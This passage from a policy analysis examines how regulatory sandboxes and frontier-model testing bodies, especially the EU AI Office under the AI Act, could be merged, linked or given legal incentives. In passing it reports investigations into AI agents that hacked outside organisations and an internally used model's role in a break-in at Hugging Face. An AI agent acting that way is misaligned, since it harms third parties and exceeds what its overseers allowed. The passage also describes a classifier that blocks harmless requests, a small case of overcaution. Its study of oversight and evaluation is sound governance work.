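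Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic has drafted a bill for the industry it competes in, and a large company can absorb resident evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a small one can. But Amodei's plan targets frontier developers, so most start-ups would be exempt if Congress defined that group carefully. The objection is stronger for a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, because the company would face the full cost before it had their income.

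Sacks and the safety advocates who criticised the leaked bill could both be partly right. A law might impose expensive procedures on new competitors and still make it nearly impossible to stop an established company's dangerous model. Public funding for the tests would reduce the cost to new competitors. Licensing evaluators and letting a public body choose them would make it easier to stop a dangerous model.

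A temporary hold is also worth considering. If a test result crossed a preset threshold, the testing body could delay the release for 30 days and would need a court's approval to extend the delay. EU sandbox authorities have a similar power to suspend a trial temporarily. If the government's case was weak, the developer would lose at most a month, and the government would not have to prove an imminent catastrophe before it had finished its tests.

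## Whether the two could be merged or linked

A government could make one body responsible for both sandboxes and model tests, keep two bodies that share findings, or offer developers legal relief in return for submitting their models for testing. The European Union has gone furthest towards a single body, because its AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the products built on them.

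### The AI Office as a single body

Suppose a frontier developer builds recruitment software on its own model and sells it in Europe. The AI Office supervises the model under Article 88 of the AI Act and can evaluate it under Article 92. Because the same company made the model and the software, Article 75(1) also makes the AI Office the only authority that supervises the software. If a start-up sells similar software built on another company's model, a national authority supervises that software instead.

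The office gained some of these powers when the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The European Parliament and Council extended the office's role to companies in the same corporate group to make supervision more coherent and effective. If the developer bought a start-up that already used its model, supervision of the start-up's software would move from the national authority to the office.

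| Article | What the AI Office can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | Supervise general-purpose models | Covers models, not the products built on them |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks |
| 75(1) | Supervise systems whose provider also made the model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | For a provider's own systems, exceptions include medical devices, critical infrastructure and some uses by banks and police |
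| 75(1e) | Take charge of outside assessments of those systems before sale | Must pass the work to outside assessors |
| 57(3a) | Open a sandbox for those systems | Optional, and small companies have priority |

The sandbox is the weakest part of this arrangement. Unlike national governments, the AI Office has no deadline for opening one and doesn't appear to have announced an opening. The sandbox would also be limited to AI systems, so the developer could bring its recruitment software but not an unreleased model.

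Small companies get priority, but most start-ups could not qualify because they rent their models. To qualify, a company generally has to have developed the underlying model, belong to the same group as its developer, or run AI on a very large platform. A few small European model developers could meet these conditions.

The AI Office's power over assessments before sale, under Article 75(1e), is also limited. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including recruitment software, don't need an outside assessor, so in most cases the Office won't have a chance to examine a frontier developer's product before it goes on sale. The exceptions are biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces.

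A combined office would still have a practical advantage. If the recruitment software began rejecting older applicants after an update, the sandbox team could ask the colleagues who supervise the model whether other products had the same problem. A national authority would have to ask another body, or a developer with no duty to answer.

### Whether the AI Office can test before release

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has obtained don't settle the question. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must consult the European AI Board before either kind of evaluation. Article 92(7), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the Office to discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with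 the company before asking for access.

Access can then include the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can use, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests, whereas UK AISI has to negotiate for that guarantee. A developer that refuses access can be fined, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

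It is much less clear whether the office can use these powers before a model's release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers argue developers' testing is outside the office's powers because Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. But Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

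The Commission's July regulation gives some support to Stan's reading. In an emergency, the Commission can stop a developer from making a model available on the market if there appears to be an infringement. But in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, "making available" means any commercial supply, while "placing on the market" means the first supply. The emergency power might therefore apply only to further supply of a model already on the market.

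Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that developers use themselves but never release. This matters in practice because OpenAI found that a model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that the exclusion ends at the first deployment, even if that is inside the company. But it acknowledges that the Act refers to "putting into service" for AI systems and not directly for general-purpose models, so a developer could argue that using a model internally doesn't bring it under the Act. An American company could add that its engineers are in California, while the Act's definition covers a company's own use "in the Union".

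Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 June, gives it to its own engineers on 10 June and releases it on 1 July. The AI Office could begin an evaluation on 1 July under the narrow reading, but might be able to begin on 10 June under the broad one. That would give it three weeks before release, about as long as a typical test by UK AISI. No court has decided which reading is correct, so the office can't yet rely on Article 92 for pre-deployment testing.

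So far the office has mainly requested information, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin. If the answers are also insufficient, the office would have grounds to evaluate models already on sale. It doesn't appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92.

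Even with full access, the office would be short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office can hire outside experts, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it will exclude some of the people the office most needs, because many of the best evaluators work for developers.

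Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) considers such access necessary but not sufficient, because developers still make many of the judgements behind a safety claim, such as when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices, so that developers have to show what they decided but remain free to decide it. For example, if one developer stopped a hacking test after 2 million tokens and another after 50 million, the AI Office would know not to treat the two clean results as equal.

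The office is already considering a related approach called "embedded evaluations", and plans a workshop on it in January 2027. Independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade such evaluators and when a developer could delay or redact their findings. Evaluators already inside a company could see a model long before its release, regardless of what a court eventually decided about Article 92.

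The legal gap is a serious objection to relying on the AI Office as a single body, but the office could partly close the gap by asking developers for voluntary early access, as UK AISI does. A developer that refused would know that the office, unlike UK AISI, could use Article 92 to demand much deeper access on the day of release.

### Two bodies that refer problems to each other

Most countries don't have a body like the AI Office, but many could link the bodies they have. A sandbox authority would test the product, and a testing institute would test the model. Each would tell the other when it found something outside its own job.

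When the model in the medical-advice app recommends lethal doses after certain wording, the sandbox authority first has to find out whether the fault lies in the app or the model. An engineer can send the same wording to the model through its ordinary developer interface, without the app's instructions. If the model recommends a lethal dose in 14 of 20 attempts, the problem is at least partly in the model. If it never does so in 20 attempts, the app is the more likely cause, although 20 attempts could still miss a fault that appears up to 14% of the time.

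If the model is at fault, the authority sends the testing institute the wording, the model version, the settings and the number of failures. The institute doesn't need patients' records or the start-up's business plans. Its researchers try to reproduce the failure, with and without the model's safeguards, and check whether other models fail in the same way. They then report the flaw to the developer and agree on a date for a fix.

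The institute needs to tell the authority whether the flaw is real, which versions have it, when the developer expects to fix it and what the start-up should do until then. The authority doesn't need to know any other ways of triggering the flaw that the researchers may have found. Leaving these out protects the developer, and also protects patients if someone leaks the authority's files.

Confidentiality is harder to manage when the institute discovers a problem first. Suppose its researchers find that an unreleased model gives worse advice about medicines than its predecessor. Warning the sandbox authority would reveal that the new model exists, which the developer may want to hide for commercial reasons. If its agreement with the developer allowed it, the institute could prepare the warning and send it on the day of release, before the start-up switches models.

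The start-up also has a say over its own information, including its exit report, so an authority should ask for its consent to referrals when writing the sandbox plan. If the authority waits until it finds a serious flaw, the start-up may refuse for fear of offending its supplier.

The AI Act already contains some referral routes. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can refer the matter to the office, describing the facts and the rules involved. The office must respond within four months, by which time the developer might have replaced the model, and the response can simply explain why the office won't act.

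There is a faster route for products built on another company's model. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office for help. The office must, within 30 days, supply any information it considers relevant. This procedure is better suited to investigating products on sale than to sandbox trials, but a government could adopt the same deadline for referrals from its sandbox. Start-ups can also complain to the AI Office about their suppliers, and the office has opened a reporting channel for them, according to Mätzler.

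### When an update requires a new test

The two bodies also need to agree on which tests to repeat when the model or the app changes. The table shows a workable division of labour for the medical-advice app.

| Change | Testing institute | Sandbox authority |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | Repeats its main tests of capabilities and safeguards | Repeats the most dangerous medical cases before patients use the new version |
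| The developer changes a safety filter | Repeats the safeguard tests | Checks for harmful answers and for useful answers that the filter now blocks |
| The start-up changes the app's instructions or guidelines | No new test | Repeats the cases that the change could affect |
| The app gains a new function, such as ordering medicines | Advises on how reliably the model uses tools | Tests the function and decides whether the trial needs tighter limits |

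A change to a filter can easily look harmless to the institute. When Anthropic added a stronger classifier to Fable 5, the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. A similar filter in a medical app might stop the app from discussing an overdose with a parent whose child had just swallowed some pills. The sandbox authority would see a dangerous failure in a change that the institute would record as a stronger safeguard.

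Referral could also avoid much duplicated testing. Suppose EU sandboxes host 40 products built on five frontier models, and developers update each model four times a year. If sandbox authorities tested the model behind each product after every update, they would run 160 tests a year. If one institute tested the five models and shared its conclusions, it would run 20. At the earlier illustrative price of $20,000 a test, the annual cost would fall from $3.2 million to $400,000, excluding staff costs.

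But the same system could overwhelm the institute with small problems. If each of the 27 national authorities referred two cases a month and each case took a specialist two days, the institute would need about five people to answer them, equivalent to one in seven of the staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit.

Authorities could reduce the load by referring only failures that could cause serious harm and that also occur without the app. If this removed three-quarters of the cases, handling the rest would take little more than one person. Each authority would need an engineer to screen the cases, but it needs one anyway to check companies' tests.

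### Links that already exist

Singapore has connected product testing to wider technical work, mainly through standards rather than individual referrals. Officials use the results of its assurance sandbox to develop testing standards for generative AI. According to Andrews's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, Singapore also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. In the pilot, an independent firm evaluated one of Standard Chartered's AI applications, which let the bank compare its own methods with those of others.

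This spreads knowledge with little effort, and no one has to share an unreleased model. But it is too slow to address the lethal-dose flaw, because patients need the developer to fix the model now, while a standard might help the next company design a better test.

Britain could link the two more fully through UK AISI, the AI Airlock and the proposed AI Growth Lab. Before the Growth Lab relaxed a rule for a product built on a frontier model, it could ask UK AISI whether that model had weaknesses relevant to the product. There doesn't appear to be a formal route for such questions yet. Japan and South Korea also have testing institutes and regulatory sandboxes, but run them as separate programmes.

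FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use, is one model for dividing the work. Outside assessors examine a service, and government officials decide whether to authorise it. The Federation of American Scientists partly bases its proposal for independent checks of frontier models on this procedure. Testing institutes and sandboxes could divide the work the same way, with the institute supplying technical findings and the sandbox authority deciding whether real patients can use the product.

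### Legal relief in return for testing

Neither arrangement gives a developer much reason to submit a model early. OpenAI suggested an incentive in March 2025, in its proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Companies that worked voluntarily with a federal body, perhaps a redesigned version of what is now CAISI, would receive relief from state AI rules.

Offering relief from state laws in exchange for testing could make voluntary access more dependable, because a developer that withheld a model would lose the relief. Congress would have to tie the relief to each tested model. If it preempted state laws for the whole industry, a company that refused testing would benefit as much as one that took part.

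Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would be harder to combine with model testing, because few of the federal rules it could waive restrict the release of a frontier model. But many companies that build products on these models would want waivers. The government could grant waivers only to companies that use a model CAISI has tested, which would give developers a commercial reason to submit their models. CAISI could test open models without waiting for their developers to submit them, so start-ups that use those models could still qualify.

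California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not become law that year, would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Developers with a certificate would have gained a legal defence if sued over injury or property damage. The nonprofit Fathom promoted the bill as a way to get more expert oversight without the state having to do all the testing.

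Private certifiers could add capacity quickly, but they would depend on fees from the developers they certify, so a strict certifier might lose customers to a lenient one. The attorney general could withdraw a lenient certifier's approval, but perhaps only after it had certified a dangerous model. Having a public body assign certifiers to developers would be safer.

Protection from lawsuits can also make developers less careful. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident with $10 billion in damages. The expected cost is $10 million a year. A safety measure that halves the risk saves $5 million, so a developer that has to pay for the accident would spend $3 million on it. If the law removes the developer's liability, the measure saves it nothing. Victims would still suffer the same losses, with less chance of compensation.

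A government that offers relief also has to decide what a developer must do to receive it. If submitting a model for testing is enough, a company could receive relief for a model that performed very badly. If the model has to pass, passing becomes a form of certification, which UK AISI has said its evaluations can't support.

The best compromise would probably be to reward developers for cooperating without reducing their liability for harm. A developer that gave early access, fixed serious flaws and reported incidents could use the federal report in place of similar state audits, which would save it time and money. Developers might consider this too small a reward, but governments should try it before offering immunity.

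### What a merger would risk

A single body that ran both the sandbox and the pre-deployment testing would have to judge companies it had advised. EU law already allows this in national sandboxes. At the AI Office, the same conflict of interest could involve a model that millions of people use.

Separate teams for advice and enforcement would help, but the office would also need a rule on what they can tell each other. The office can use information it collects while supervising a system only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include enforcing the rules on models, so this limit would do little to reassure a developer. A better rule would require the advisers to report serious dangers to the enforcement team immediately, but to keep ordinary mistakes confidential if the company disclosed and corrected them during a trial.

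Developers might also tell a regulator less than they tell a tester with no power to fine them. The evidence is mixed. Developers have given UK AISI, which can't fine them, models without guardrails and details of their safeguards, while the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. But the office was investigating incidents, when any company would be cautious, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.

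A testing institute could receive developers' reports of near misses on terms similar to those used in US aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for the US aviation regulator, partly because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. The scheme keeps the reports away from the regulator's enforcement staff, and a pilot who promptly reports a violation can usually avoid a penalty unless the violation was deliberate or criminal.

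Customers could also mistake a clean test result for approval, especially if the tester had legal power over the model. Suppose 10% of new models have a certain dangerous flaw, and a test finds the flaw in 80% of the models that have it. After a clean result, a model still has about a 2% chance of having the flaw. That may be good enough for a chatbot that recommends films, but it is alarming if the flaw would help someone make a biological weapon. Keeping the bodies separate would not remove this confusion, since companies can also advertise a test by UK AISI. Separation would at least make it easier to explain that the tester had not authorised the product.

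A merger could also take scarce specialists away from testing the most dangerous models. Hundreds of companies might want advice about their products, while only a handful develop frontier models. Managers under pressure to shorten the queue for advice could easily move a cyber specialist from a difficult model test to ten simple product reviews. A merged body would need a budget and staff reserved for frontier testing.

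### What separation costs

Keeping the bodies separate can also make developers repeat work. A frontier developer that sold its own medical app in Europe would deal with the AI Office about the model, a national regulator about the app, and a data protection authority about patients' records. Each might ask for similar documents in a different format. A shared file could remove much of this repetition, provided each authority could open only the parts it needed.

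Keeping the bodies separate also makes more of the work depend on developers giving access voluntarily. A sandbox authority can wait months for a testing institute's answer if the institute must first negotiate access to the model. The AI Office can demand access to a model on the European market. But its new inspection powers over systems cover only premises in the Union, and the leading American developers train their models mostly elsewhere. An American ban on sharing a model abroad could also make the office's powers ineffective, along with any British access law.

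The most serious drawback is that each body could do its job well and still miss a danger that appears only when the model and the product work together. For example, an institute might find that a model gives sound medical advice in short conversations, and the sandbox authority might find nothing wrong in a two-week test of an app that uses the model. Their ordinary tests would not reveal a problem that arises after three months, when the app's long-term memory might contain an old diagnosis that a doctor has since corrected, and a new version of the model might give that diagnosis too much weight.

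The two bodies could look for such failures together without merging. Before a large real-world trial, the institute could lend the sandbox authority one or two engineers for a week. They would work with doctors to write patient histories covering several months, give these to the current model and any successor the developer would share, and look for advice that changed for no medical reason. The engineers would also bring back to the institute a better idea of how people use the models it tests.
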